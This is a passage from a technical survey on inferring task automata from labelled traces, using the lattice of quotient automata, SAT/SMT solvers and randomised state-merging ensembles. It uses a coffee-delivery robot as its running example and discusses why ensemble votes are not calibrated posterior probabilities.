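A learner with access to a teacher can use the order of the lattice to eliminate several candidates with one membership query. If the teacher rejects a trace that a candidate accepts, the learner can eliminate that candidate and every more general one. If the teacher accepts a trace that a candidate rejects, the learner can eliminate that candidate and every more specific one. In the example, a query about *ccco* eliminates the two automata for one or more coffees followed by an office visit if the teacher rejects the trace, and the other five if the teacher accepts it.

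This works without complications only if the accepted traces are structurally complete for the target. In *An Incremental Interactive Algorithm for Regular Grammar Inference*, Parekh and Honavar (1996) relaxed that assumption. Their learner uses what they call safe queries to eliminate candidates while the lattice is still changing. Once the accepted traces are structurally complete, the lattice stops changing, the learner treats all queries as safe, and the algorithm converges to the target.

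Before that point, a "yes" from the teacher could mislead the learner, because a candidate may have merged the right states and still reject the trace if the tree has no branch for it yet. If the learner asks about *oco* in the example and the teacher accepts it, all seven candidates are wrong as they stand, although the merges in one of them may be correct. A "no" can reliably eliminate a candidate, because a set of merges that makes the automaton accept a rejected trace will still do so however many branches the tree gains.

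### What the lattice leaves out

With Sample A alone, the accepted trace is *co* and the tree has three states. Merging any two of them makes the automaton accept ε, *c* or *o*, so the tree is its own only consistent quotient. However, 54 complete three-state DFAs fit the sample, including the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton. Neither of these is a quotient of the tree, because *co* uses only two of each one's six transitions.

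Adding the label *cco* reduces the 54 DFAs to 24 but increases the number of consistent automata in the lattice from one to seven. A version space over a fixed hypothesis class cannot grow as labels arrive, but in the lattice the accepted traces also define the class. Bounds that depend on the size of a fixed class therefore do not apply directly to the lattice.

Each of the 24 remaining DFAs fills the gaps in an automaton from the border set without adding a state or contradicting a label. In 18 of them, a second coffee leaves the state unchanged, and these are all the ways to complete the repeat-coffee automaton under those constraints. The other six are all the ways to complete the any-second automaton. So merging has correctly found the parts of the automaton that the accepted traces provide evidence about, but the quotients treat each remaining gap as a rejection.

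This is a serious defect for a learner meant to track its own uncertainty. All seven candidates reject *oco*, in which the robot looks into the office, fetches coffee and comes back. Treating the lattice as a version space therefore implies that the label of *oco* is settled, but the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton both accept it. The candidates agree because no accepted trace happens to begin with *o*.

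The right additional data can fix this. If the observer adds the accepted trace *occoco* to Sample A, the accepted traces use every transition of both the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton, so both are then in the lattice. The tree now has nine states and 21,147 partitions. A competent robot is unlikely to produce such a trace, because it contains a wasted office visit, a wasted coffee and two events after the task is complete. Structural completeness is therefore a strong assumption for task automata, particularly if episodes end at the first success. A learner that knows success is permanent can at least fill in the missing transitions after success itself.

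### Nondeterminism and over-general automata

Restricting the search to DFAs loses further languages. Suppose the only accepted trace is *occ*, and the task is any number of rounds, each with one office visit followed by one or more coffees. A two-state nondeterministic automaton describes this task, and *occ* uses all of its transitions. The minimal DFA also needs a transition that starts a second round, and *occ* never uses it, so the lattice contains this language only as a nondeterministic automaton.

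In *What is the Search Space for the Inference of Non Deterministic, Unambiguous and Deterministic Automata?*, Coste and Fredouille argue that nondeterministic automata suit the search for a smallest explanation better than DFAs do, since they can be more compact, but they are also harder to infer. As a compromise, Coste and Fredouille introduce the inference of unambiguous automata, which may be nondeterministic but have at most one accepting run for each trace. The space of these automata shares many properties with the space of DFAs, and both are lattices under suitable operations for moving between automata. The nondeterministic automaton in the table is ambiguous because it accepts *co* in two ways.

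Determinism also means that one merge can force many others, so a learner may jump from a very specific automaton to a very general one. Dupont and Miclet work through an example with an 11-state tree, where the target accepts traces with an even number of *b*'s. After a successful first merge, RPNI tries to merge the state *b* with the start state. This forces eight further merges and leaves a single state that accepts every trace. The rejected traces rule out that automaton, so RPNI discards it and continues its search, but with fewer rejected traces it might have kept it.

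*Phase Transitions within Grammatical Inference* examines this problem more generally and finds no phase transition, meaning no abrupt change in how much the automata accept, across the whole hypothesis space. But in the part of the space that standard DFA-merging algorithms search, a severe gap makes intermediate degrees of generality hard to reach. The heuristics of RPNI and a related algorithm, RED-BLUE, partly overcome the gap but tend to over-generalise. For a task automaton, over-generalising means counting failed episodes as successes. Collecting the results of many such searches might not correct this, since they could all err in the same direction.

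## Listing every smallest consistent automaton with SAT and SMT solvers

A merging algorithm tries one sequence of merges at a time and can overlook automata that fit the data equally well. A learner can instead write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the consistent automata with *n* states, and pass it to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no automaton of that size fits the data.

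Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether a DFA of a given size fits a sample is NP-complete. Pitt and Warmuth later showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a consistent DFA whose size is even within a polynomial of the smallest (cited in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016). Solvers can still handle many instances of practical size.

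### From a sample to a formula

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. Heule and Verwer's *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* gives the translation that most later tools use. The translation starts from a prefix tree of both the accepted and the rejected traces. For Sample A, this tree has the four states ε, *c*, *o* and *co*. The state *co* is labelled "accepted" and the other three are labelled "rejected". A prefix that the observer never labelled would have no label in the tree.

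To find an automaton, the solver assigns each tree state to an automaton state. Heule and Verwer treat this as colouring the tree, with one colour for each automaton state. The formula has three kinds of variables:

- *x*<sub>*v*,*i*</sub> is true if tree state *v* maps to automaton state *i*.
- *y*<sub>*a*,*i*,*j*</sub> is true if the symbol *a* leads from automaton state *i* to automaton state *j*.
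- *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is true if automaton state *i* accepts.

The clauses below link them, where *p* is the parent of tree state *v* and *a* is the symbol on the transition from *p* to *v*.

| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Each tree state maps to exactly one automaton state | *x*<sub>*v*,0</sub> ∨ … ∨ *x*<sub>*v*,*n*−1</sub>, and ¬*x*<sub>*v*,*i*</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>*v*,*j*</sub> for *i* ≠ *j* |
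| Each automaton state has exactly one transition per symbol | the same two clauses for the *y* variables |
| The automaton's transitions agree with the tree's | *x*<sub>*p*,*i*</sub> ∧ *x*<sub>*v*,*j*</sub> → *y*<sub>*a*,*i*,*j*</sub>, and *x*<sub>*p*,*i*</sub> ∧ *y*<sub>*a*,*i*,*j*</sub> → *x*<sub>*v*,*j*</sub> |
| Accepted traces end in accepting states | *x*<sub>*v*,*i*</sub> → *z*<sub>*i*</sub> if *v* has the label "accepted" |
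| Rejected traces end in rejecting states | *x*<sub>*v*,*i*</sub> → ¬*z*<sub>*i*</sub> if *v* has the label "rejected" |
| Conflicting tree states stay apart | ¬*x*<sub>*v*,*i*</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>*w*,*i*</sub> if *v* and *w* conflict |

Two tree states conflict if merging them would eventually put an accepted and a rejected trace in the same state. The other clauses already imply the last row, but including it reduces the solver's work. In Heule and Verwer's tests, such redundant clauses made the formula about four times as large, but the larger version did best on the hardest problems.

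For Sample A and three states, the formula has 33 variables and 118 clauses. One solution maps ε and *o* to state 0, *c* to state 1 and *co* to state 2, as the coffee automaton does. Another maps ε to 0, both *c* and *o* to 1, and *co* to 2, as the second-stop automaton does.

The number of clauses grows as *n*²|*V*|, where |*V*| is the number of tree states. A more direct encoding without the *y* variables compares pairs of tree states, so its size grows as *n*²|*V*|². For a tree with a thousand states, the *y* variables shrink the formula by a factor of roughly a thousand.

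### Finding the smallest size

The formula is for a fixed *n*, so the learner starts with a small *n* and adds a state each time the solver reports that no solution exists. The first *n* with a solution is the smallest possible size, because the solver has ruled out every smaller one.

Heule and Verwer skip some early rounds by looking for a clique, a set of tree states that all conflict with each other. Each member of a clique needs its own automaton state. In Sample A, *co* conflicts with the other three tree states because their labels differ. The tree states ε and *c* also conflict, since merging them would put *o* and *co* in the same state. So ε, *c* and *co* form a clique, and the search can begin with three-state automata.

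### One automaton under many names

The formula refers to states by number, so even with the start state fixed as 0, each automaton appears as (*n* − 1)! separate solutions, one for each way to number the other states. The 54 three-state DFAs for Sample A therefore appear as 108 solutions, and a ten-state automaton would appear 362,880 times. Ulyantsev and colleagues count *n*! copies because their basic formula does not fix the start state.

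Symmetry-breaking clauses remove the copies by allowing only one numbering. Ulyantsev and colleagues use the order in which a breadth-first search discovers the states. The search begins at the start state and follows its transitions in alphabetical order of their symbols, then does the same for each state in the order it found them. To express this in clauses, they define the parent of a state as the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. The clauses then impose three conditions:

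- Every state except the start state has a parent with a lower number than its own.
- The parent of state *j* + 1 never has a lower number than the parent of state *j*.
- If two consecutive states have the same parent, the one that the parent reaches by the alphabetically earlier symbol comes first.

In Sample A, this order means that *c* reaches state 1 and *co* reaches state 2. In the other numbering, *c* leads from 0 to 2 and no transition leads from 0 to 1. State 1 then has no parent with a lower number, which violates the first condition. Excluding this numbering leaves 54 solutions, one per automaton.

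The learner can also break symmetry with a clique, by fixing a different number for each of its members in advance. If the clique has *k* members, this still leaves (*n* − *k*)! copies of each automaton. Whether this method is faster than breadth-first numbering has depended on the implementation. The slides for *BFS-based Symmetry Breaking Predicates for DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Shalyto and Zakirzyanov, 2015) report that the clique method was clearly faster on noise-free data. But in the 2016 experiments, breadth-first numbering took an average of 196 seconds on 13-state problems, and the clique method took 1,146. From 14 states on, the clique method solved fewer than half of the problems within an hour.

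The number of clauses needed for breadth-first numbering grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the alphabet size. Zakirzyanov, Morgado and colleagues reduced this to the product of the alphabet size and the square of the number of states in *Efficient Symmetry Breaking for SAT-based Minimum DFA Inference*. The reduction matters most for tasks with many kinds of event.

### Solve, block, solve again

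A solver normally stops at its first solution. To get the next one, the learner adds a blocking clause, which excludes the automaton just found. If *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*m*</sub> are the variables for that automaton's transitions, with *m* equal to *n* times the number of symbols, the clause is

$$\neg y_1 \lor \neg y_2 \lor \dots \lor \neg y_m.$$

After the solver returns an automaton, the learner adds a constraint that requires at least one transition to be different. The learner repeats this until the solver reports that no solution is left, which proves that the list is complete. For Sample A, this takes 55 solver calls, of which 54 return an automaton and the last returns none.

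A blocking clause that covers only the transitions can exclude automata that haven't been listed yet. Ulyantsev and colleagues reason that the transitions define the whole DFA, but this holds only if each state has a labelled trace that ends in it. Suppose coffee (*c*) is the only event, and the observer has rejected ε, accepted *cc* and rejected *ccc*. In one three-state solution, *c* leads from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 back to 0. No labelled trace ends in state 1, so it may accept or reject, and blocking the transitions alone removes both automata. Adding the *z* variables to the clause prevents this. The problem doesn't arise when an agent observes a reward at every step, because every prefix then has a label.

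### Transitions that no trace uses

The four traces of Sample A never use three of the six transitions in a three-state DFA, so each of the two possible targets of the *o* transition from state 0 leaves 27 ways to complete the DFA.

Ulyantsev and colleagues avoid listing all these completions by adding clauses that turn every unused transition into a loop. For Sample A, their method returns two automata, the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton, and leaves out the other 52.

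The loops are harmless if the learner treats them as placeholders. Every state of a smallest automaton lies on the path of some observed trace, so an automaton with *m* unused transitions stands for exactly *n*<sup>*m*</sup> automata, and the learner can recover all 54 from the two listed. If the learner treats the loops as real transitions, it becomes overconfident about some labels. For example, both listed automata accept *cco*, but only 24 of the 54 do.

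Loops are also a reasonable assumption for tasks, since most events leave most tasks unchanged. The two listed automata hold about 22% of the posterior probability under Topper and colleagues' prior, which favours loops, but less than 4% under a uniform prior.

### How often several smallest automata fit

Ulyantsev and colleagues tested how well solvers find all the smallest automata. They generated random DFAs over two symbols, labelled random traces with them, and ran 100 instances of each size with a limit of one hour. The table gives the number of instances with more than one smallest automaton, with the mean time to find them all in brackets. Unused transitions are loops, so an instance counts as having more than one only if its automata differ in transitions that the data use.

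| States in the generating DFA | 5 traces per state | 10 traces per state | 25 traces per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 (0.6 s) | 31 (0.8 s) | 14 (2.0 s) |
| 8 | 91 (2.3 s) | 36 (2.4 s) | 11 (7.3 s) |
| 10 | 99 (7.8 s) | 43 (5.2 s) | 12 (13.7 s) |
| 12 | 100 (62.9 s) | 52 (13.3 s) | 8 (26.2 s) |

So with little data, a learner that returns one smallest automaton is nearly always choosing among several. There are about 40 times as many accessible ten-state DFAs as there are possible patterns of 50 labels, so 50 labeled traces cannot single out most of these DFAs. With 250 traces, the smallest automaton was unique in 88 of the 100 instances.

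Ulyantsev and colleagues counted the ambiguous instances but not the automata in each, so the experiment does not show how large the ambiguity was, though the search times give some indication. For small automata, the search takes longer with more traces because they make the formula larger. For twelve states, however, the smallest samples took the longest, probably because there were many more solutions to find.

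These times are for an incremental solver, which keeps what it has learned when the learner adds a blocking clause. A solver that started again after each solution averaged 2,051 seconds on the smallest samples for twelve states, over 30 times as long. A backtracking search without a solver was slightly faster for five states, but with ten or more states it finished fewer than half of the smallest-sample instances within the hour.

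### Functions instead of true-or-false variables

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends SAT to formulas that contain functions, equations and inequalities. In the basic method, a SAT solver treats each equation as a true-or-false variable and proposes a solution. A second program checks whether the chosen equations can all be true at once. If they can't, it adds a clause that rules out the contradiction, and the SAT solver tries again.

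Smetsers (2017), in *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem*, used this to write the DFA problem much more briefly. A function π maps each tree state to an automaton state, δ is the transition function, and λ gives each automaton state's label. If *q*<sub>*w*</sub> is the tree state for the trace *w*, the conditions are

$$\delta(\pi(q_w),a)=\pi(q_{wa}), \qquad \lambda(\pi(q_w))=\text{the label of } w, \qquad 0\le\pi(q_w)<n.$$

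The first condition applies to every transition of the tree, the second to every labelled trace and the third to every tree state. No separate condition is needed to make transitions deterministic, because a function always gives the same output for the same input.

The same approach works for Mealy machines, which output a symbol on every transition. A reward machine whose rewards depend only on its state and the current event is a Mealy machine with numbers as outputs. Here λ takes a state and a symbol, and its value must equal the observed output. An episode with the trace *co* and the rewards 0 and 1 adds the conditions λ(π(*q*<sub>ε</sub>), *c*) = 0 and λ(π(*q*<sub>*c*</sub>), *o*) = 1. To list all the solutions, the learner blocks each one it finds by requiring δ or λ to differ from it in at least one value. *Model Learning as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (Smetsers, Fiterau-Brostean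 and Vaandrager, 2018) extends the method to register automata, which can also store data values.

Smetsers reported that this encoding was faster than Heule and Verwer's, but the comparison used only automata with one symbol that accept traces whose length is a multiple of *k*, for *k* up to 12. Zakirzyanov and colleagues see no clear improvement in using SMT, since SMT solvers also translate the problem into propositional logic. Small changes in how the formula is written can matter more than the choice of logic. Smetsers reconstructed a Mealy machine of a VISA bank card in 9.5 seconds when the formula listed the possible values of π one by one, and in 289 seconds when it used inequalities as above.

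An SMT solver can also rank solutions. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) suggests using one to find the automaton with the most loops, which may be easier to interpret. For a fixed number of states, that automaton is also the MAP estimate under the loop-favouring prior, because each loop multiplies the prior probability by the same factor. Blocking each automaton found and solving again would list the candidates in decreasing order of posterior probability, so the learner could stop early and still have the most probable ones.

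### Wrong labels

To allow for wrong labels, Ulyantsev and colleagues add a variable *f*<sub>*v*</sub> for each labelled tree state *v*, which is true if the label of *v* may be wrong. The clauses for accepted and rejected traces then apply only where *f*<sub>*v*</sub> is false, and further clauses allow at most *K* of these variables to be true. The learner can no longer determine which tree states conflict, so it cannot use cliques, but breadth-first numbering still works.

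Allowing errors changes which automaton is smallest. If one label in Sample A may be wrong, a one-state automaton that rejects every trace fits, and a search for the smallest automaton returns it, which implies that the task is impossible. But at an error rate of 10%, each three-state automaton that fits all four labels has nine times the likelihood of the one-state automaton. So the learner must weigh size against errors, for example by listing the candidates for each size and number of errors and then applying Bayes' rule.

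Noise also slows the solver. Ulyantsev and colleagues used a solver to prove that no five-state DFA fitted 250 traces with 1% of the labels wrong. This took 12 seconds with breadth-first numbering and 257 seconds without it. For seven states the proof took an average of 995 seconds, and with 2% of the labels wrong no run finished within the half-hour limit. An evolutionary algorithm found a fitting automaton faster when more than 4% of the labels were wrong, but it cannot prove that none exists.

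### How many states a solver can handle

*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) shrinks the prefix tree before translating it, by merging states whose labels agree on all continuations. In samples from a problem in game theory, this reduced a tree of 20.7 million states to 2,533. On random samples with 50 traces per state, merging made the tree about three times smaller and the solver about three times faster. DFAMiner found a smallest automaton within 20 minutes for at least 97% of the 13-state instances, about a third of the 15-state ones and at most 5% of the 16-state ones. The two older tools in the comparison solved 74% and 82% of the 13-state instances.

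Zakirzyanov and colleagues had earlier solved much larger instances, also with two symbols and 50 random traces per state. Their tool found smallest automata with 30 states in 95 of 100 cases within ten minutes, and with 36 states in 12 of 100. The solvers differed, but a gap this large suggests that the number of states predicts an instance's difficulty poorly.

Laumen and colleagues tested solvers inside a learner that starts without data and asks a teacher to label traces. The teacher may also answer "don't care." Their algorithm uses an SMT encoding that extends Smetsers's. It solved 1,805 of 1,900 problems with 4 to 23 states within 200 seconds each, but only 54 of the 95 largest. Without redundant clauses that keep conflicting tree states apart, the algorithm became impractical at 12 states. Even with these clauses, the solver took over 95% of the running time on most problems.

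Another way to save time is to start with a small subset of the traces. Zakirzyanov (2020) does this, then checks the resulting automaton against the full sample and adds traces that the automaton mislabels.

These limits apply to finding a single automaton, and they are unlikely to matter for a task like coffee delivery, which needs only a few states. A complete list takes at least one solver call per automaton, so the number of solutions can make listing impractical long before the number of states does.

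### Automata that are not the smallest

Even a complete list of the smallest automata leaves out the true task if that task needs more states. Suppose visiting the office without coffee permanently spoils the task. The automaton for this rule needs a fourth state to record that this has happened. It fits Sample A, but a learner that lists only the 54 three-state DFAs gives it zero probability.

The obvious remedy is to continue the search at *n* + 1 states. If unused transitions are set as loops, a four-state search on Sample A adds only one automaton, the one for this rule. If unused transitions can lead anywhere, a count by hand gives 3,392 accessible four-state DFAs that fit the sample. Of these, 647 accept the same languages as the 54 smallest automata, and the other 2,745 each accept a different new language. The smallest automata therefore account for less than 2% of the languages that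 fit Sample A with at most four states.

Heule and Verwer defend choosing the smallest automaton by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is the best. In Bayesian terms, this requires a prior that falls steeply with the number of states. For the three-state DFAs to hold half of the posterior probability here, each three-state language must have about 51 times the prior probability of each four-state one. If each additional state only halves a language's prior probability, the three-state DFAs hold about 4%.

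Sometimes a smaller automaton than the true one is good enough. Laumen and colleagues describe an online shop that crashes when a customer removes an item after adding it twice. A DFA that accepts exactly the traces that lead to a crash needs 20 states, partly because it must track logins and logouts. A much simpler automaton describes the bug if it doesn't matter how it classifies impossible traces. This simplification doesn't work for the rule about empty-handed visits, because a robot can easily produce traces that break it.

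When there are thousands of candidates, a learner may not need the full list. Model counters, which count a formula's solutions without listing them, could give the number of automata that fit. Near-uniform samplers, which draw solutions with almost equal probability, could provide a representative sample. For the smallest automata, the sampler would not need symmetry-breaking clauses, because each automaton has the same number of copies. In the noisy version, however, an automaton with fewer errors can appear with more settings of the *f* variables, so the sampler would have to ignore those variables. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from a posterior over automata without a solver.

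In *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, Heule and Verwer note that their algorithm is unlikely to find the DFA that generated a sparse sample. Instead of relying on a single smallest automaton, they therefore ran a randomised search several times and let the resulting automata vote on the label of each new trace.

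## Ensembles of automata from randomised state merging

A learner can also build an ensemble of voting automata without a solver, by running a fast state-merging algorithm many times with some randomness in each run. This takes little compute, but the share of automata in the ensemble that accept a trace is not the probability that the true task accepts it.

### Evidence-driven state merging

Many of these ensembles build on evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Rodney Price devised for the Abbadingo One competition. Entrants had to learn random DFAs of about 64 to 512 states and label 1,800 new traces with at least 99% accuracy. In *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) explain that when data are sparse, a wrong merge often doesn't contradict any label but still constrains every later merge, so one early error leads to more. EDSM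 therefore performs the merges with the most evidence first.

The algorithm starts from the same labelled prefix tree as the SAT encoding. As in RPNI, merging two states can force further merges, which together sort the tree's states into blocks. If a block contains both an accepted and a rejected trace, the merge is invalid. Otherwise the score of the merge is

$$\sum_B \max(\ell(B)-1,\;0),$$

where ℓ(*B*) is the number of labelled tree states in block *B*. The first label in a block sets the label of the whole block, and each further label is a test that the merge has passed.

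Scoring every pair of states is slow. The faster blue-fringe version colours settled states red and any of their children that are not red blue. At first only the start state is red. A blue state that cannot merge with any red state turns red. Once every blue state has at least one valid merge, the algorithm performs the merge with the highest score and repeats.

In Sample A with the extra accepted trace *cco*, the start state ε is red. The state *c* cannot merge with ε, so *c* turns red, and *co* does too. The blue states *o* and *cc* have four valid merges in total.

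| Merge | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *o* with ε | 1 | an office visit without coffee changes nothing |
| *o* with *c* | 1 | an office visit counts as a first stop |
| *cc* with *c* | 1 | a second coffee changes nothing |
| *cc* with *co* | 0 | a second coffee completes the task |

EDSM always merges *cc* with *c*, but the two possible merges for *o* have equal scores. One leads to the coffee automaton and the other to the second-stop automaton, apart from the missing transitions after success. The tie-breaking rule determines which one the learner returns.

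Lang and colleagues estimate how much evidence a learner needs. Learning a 64-state DFA over two symbols takes at most 65 merges. If each label comparison has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong merge, and every merge passes ten comparisons, the probability that all 65 are correct is (1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>)<sup>65</sup>, or about 94%. With five comparisons per merge, it falls to 13%. In the sparsest 64-state problem of the competition, the best first merge scored only 5, and plain EDSM failed.

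One remedy is to run more than one version of the algorithm. Lang and colleagues ran blue-fringe and the slower version on 1,000 problems. Blue-fringe solved 311, the slower version solved 379, and keeping the smaller of the two DFAs for each problem solved 423.

### Where the randomness enters

By 2010, researchers had built teams of automata by merging states in arbitrary orders and had each team vote. Under certain conditions, merging in any consistent order converges to the target's minimal DFA as traces accumulate, so the random choices matter most when data are sparse.

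Three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested DFA ensembles on data from the StaMinA competition, whose traces come from software models. Kontos (2025), in *Ensemble Techniques for DFA Learning*, dropped the merge score and built each of 100 members by making random consistent merges until none remained. A second version spread the members evenly over the possible merge sequences, and a third also tried to avoid merges that earlier members had used.

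In *Adapting the EDSM Algorithm for Ensemble Learning*, Dumitru (2025) multiplied the merge score by a random factor between 1 − *r* and 1, with *r* set to 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. Each ensemble had ten members, whose votes counted in proportion to their accuracy on labelled traces held back from training (the validation set). Dumitru also built an ensemble by boosting. After training each member, he doubled the weight of the tree states where misclassified validation traces ended, so that merges involving those states took priority when training the next member.

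With *r* = 0.1, a merge that scores one point below the best can overtake it only if the best score exceeds 10. Even so, two members of such an ensemble disagreed on 37% of test traces on average, compared with 39% for *r* = 0.7. Most of the variety therefore probably came from ties and near-ties.

Cupiał (2025), in *Ensemble techniques for (P)DFA learning*, instead varied the data by reordering the symbols in each member's training traces, for example by reversing the segment between two fixed positions. Of 300 reorderings, Cupiał used the 120 that did best on validation traces and gave the resulting members equal votes.

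Another option is to train each member on a random subset of the traces. *DFA Learning* (Hristodorescu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same group, measured how this affects a single automaton rather than an ensemble. For targets of 9 to 13 states, a solver found the smallest DFA for a random half of the training traces. These DFAs labelled 93.8% of new traces correctly, compared with 80.6% for EDSM on the full training data. With a random quarter, accuracy fell to 68.5%. The DFAs learned from half the traces also mislabelled about 3% of the full training set, so an ensemble built this way can contain automata outside the version space.

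Another approach is to search over the early merges. *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges* evolves short sequences of merges and uses EDSM to complete each one.

### Accuracy, size and running time

Kontos measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on accepted traces and accuracy on rejected traces. A single EDSM automaton scored above 80% on 7 of the 20 datasets. The table shows separate averages of the published results for those 7 datasets and the other 13.

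| Method | 7 easier datasets | 13 harder datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One EDSM automaton | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| 100 automata, random merges | 91.2% | 61.2% |
| 100 automata, evenly spread merges | 89.7% | 60.4% |
| 100 automata, repeated merges avoided | 71.2% | 52.5% |

Random merging raised accuracy by ten percentage points where the single automaton did little better than chance, and lowered it by four where the single automaton did well. An accuracy of 61% is still too low for a robot to rely on.

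Dumitru's ten-member ensembles gained less. Over 100 datasets, the best ensemble averaged 61.2% balanced accuracy and a single automaton 60.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensembles made different mistakes from the single automaton. On the half of the datasets with the smallest share of accepted traces, 67% of the traces that an ensemble with *r* = 0.7 accepted were accepted correctly, compared with 52% for the single automaton. For a task automaton, that would mean fewer failed episodes counted as successes. On the other half, the ensemble accepted only 56% of the traces it should have, compared with 63% for the single automaton.

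Cupiał's segment-reversing ensemble beat the single automaton on 54 datasets, lost on 39 and tied on 7. Most of its advantage came from datasets with 20 or 50 symbols, where it won 28 times and lost 9. On datasets with two symbols it won 7 times and lost 11, which is discouraging for tasks with few kinds of event. Cupiał chose the ensemble size and the share of votes needed for acceptance using the same collection of datasets, so the results may somewhat overstate the ensemble's performance.

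Cupiał learned 300 automata for each of 100 datasets in only 565 seconds on 20 threads, which is less than 0.4 seconds of thread time per automaton. Another version discarded any automaton that agreed with one already in the ensemble on at least 90% of sampled traces. The resulting ensembles were much smaller and won on 57 datasets, but the comparisons between automata raised the running time to 1,734 seconds.

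### Why votes are not posterior probabilities

Even a very large ensemble reflects how its algorithm chooses merges. For Sample A plus *cco*, one can calculate the share of members that accept two unseen traces and compare it with the posterior over three-state DFAs.

| Method | Accepts *oo* | Accepts *cc* |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-fringe EDSM with random factors on the scores | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue-fringe with random valid merges | 1/2 | 1/2 |
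| Either method, if it turns states red only when no merge is valid | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior with a uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Posterior with the loop-favouring prior | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Noisy EDSM multiplies scores by a random factor, which leaves a score of 0 unchanged, so it never merges *cc* with *co*. Every member of the ensemble therefore rejects *cc*, however many times we run the algorithm, but 6 of the 24 three-state DFAs that fit these traces accept it.

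In the third row, the start state is the only red state when the algorithm makes its first merge. The only valid merge is *o* with ε, so every member is the coffee automaton. If the true task is the second-stop automaton, all the members make the same early mistake and vote unanimously for the wrong label. Dumitru's pseudocode uses this order. Lang and colleagues found that this order raised the median error on 100 problems from 0.4% to 39%. If Dumitru's program follows the pseudocode, both the ensembles and the single automaton may have performed worse than they could have.

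Near-copies also make a vote look more certain than it is. Suppose ten members are each right 60% of the time, and accepted and rejected traces are equally common. A unanimous vote is right 98% of the time if the members' errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if all ten are copies of one automaton. Weighting votes by accuracy does not solve this. Even with independent errors, the correct weight for a member with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is zero for a member that only guesses, whereas Dumitru's scheme gives such a member a weight of 0.5.

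Kontos's results show this overconfidence. On one dataset, the members of the ensemble that avoided repeated merges agreed almost completely, with a mean entropy (a measure of disagreement that is 1 for an even split) of about 0.01. Their balanced accuracy was 64%, while a single EDSM automaton reached 99%. Later members had few merges left to choose from, so they may have generalised too little.

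*Ensemble Techniques for PDFA Learning* (Żytkowski, 2025), another Delft bachelor's thesis, describes a related problem with probabilistic automata, which assign each trace a probability. As a randomised ensemble grows, it settles into a distribution in which some explanations have many more members than others. Żytkowski groups similar automata and keeps one from each group. This gives rarer explanations more influence, but equal weights per group are not posterior probabilities either. Żytkowski also argues for weighting members' votes equally when data are sparse, because a small validation set can't reliably show which members generalise well.

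Randomised merging cannot remove errors that come from the sample. Soubki and Heinz (2023) used training sets whose shortest traces had 20 symbols. Adding fewer than 1,000 shorter traces improved the accuracy of EDSM and RPNI by nearly 15 percentage points. Without such traces, all the members of an ensemble would lack the same information.

A learner can correct part of the problem by treating the ensemble as a list of candidates. It would minimise the automata, remove duplicates and inconsistent members, and weight the rest by prior and likelihood. Automata that the algorithm never produces would still have zero weight.

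### Testing whether votes are calibrated

Votes are calibrated if the true task accepts about 70% of the traces that 70% of members accept, and likewise for every other share. To test this, one would group fresh traces by vote share and check what fraction of each group the true task accepts. These traces must not be used to train or select the members, weight their votes or set the acceptance threshold. Estimating the true share to within five percentage points takes up to about 380 independent traces per group, or 3,800 for ten groups.

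The test would also have to cover many tasks, because one wrong merge can mislabel thousands of traces from the same task, and those traces provide little independent evidence about how often such merges happen. For an agent, the test traces should come from the behaviour it will use after learning. In very small classes, such as three-state DFAs, one can compute the posterior exactly and compare it with the ensemble's votes.

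None of the three DFA theses reports such a test. Cupiał found that the best threshold for accepting a trace was between 45% and 49% of the votes. A simple majority is therefore roughly the right cut-off on those datasets, but we cannot infer from this how often a 90% majority is wrong.

### One readable automaton or many votes

A person can read the coffee automaton and see that the task requires coffee. Kontos acknowledges that a large ensemble is much harder to interpret. It is also harder to plan with, because ten three-state automata can have up to 59,049 combinations of states. Cupiał's ensembles are even less suited to planning, since some members need to read later symbols before earlier ones and so can't follow an episode as it happens.

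On data where EDSM works well, an ensemble therefore sacrifices readability and often some accuracy. On sparse data it can improve accuracy, but a few distinct members may be more useful to a learner than the vote. Keeping only the smallest automaton, as in Lang and colleagues' experiment, preserves readability, though the learner has to complete the runs and compare sizes. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Finite Automaton Inference*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, Zandvliet (2026) found that EDSM's merge score does not indicate which merges lead to smaller DFAs. If the learner instead keeps one automaton from each group of similar members, a person can read the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton side by side and choose between them by labelling *oo*.

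## Sampling automata from a posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo

The votes of an ensemble depend on the algorithm that built it, and a complete list of consistent automata is often too long to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples automata without listing them all. It moves at random from one automaton to another, under rules that make the share of time spent at each automaton approach its posterior probability. The learner can then estimate the probability that the task accepts *oo* from the share of time the chain spends at automata that accept it, but it is hard to know how long the chain must run for the estimate to be accurate.

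### Prior and likelihood

The sampler only needs to compute the product of prior and likelihood for one automaton at a time. The prior usually has one factor each for the number of states, the transitions and the accepting states. For labelled traces with error rate η, an automaton that disagrees with *e* of *m* labels has likelihood η<sup>*e*</sup>(1 − η)<sup>*m*−*e*</sup>.

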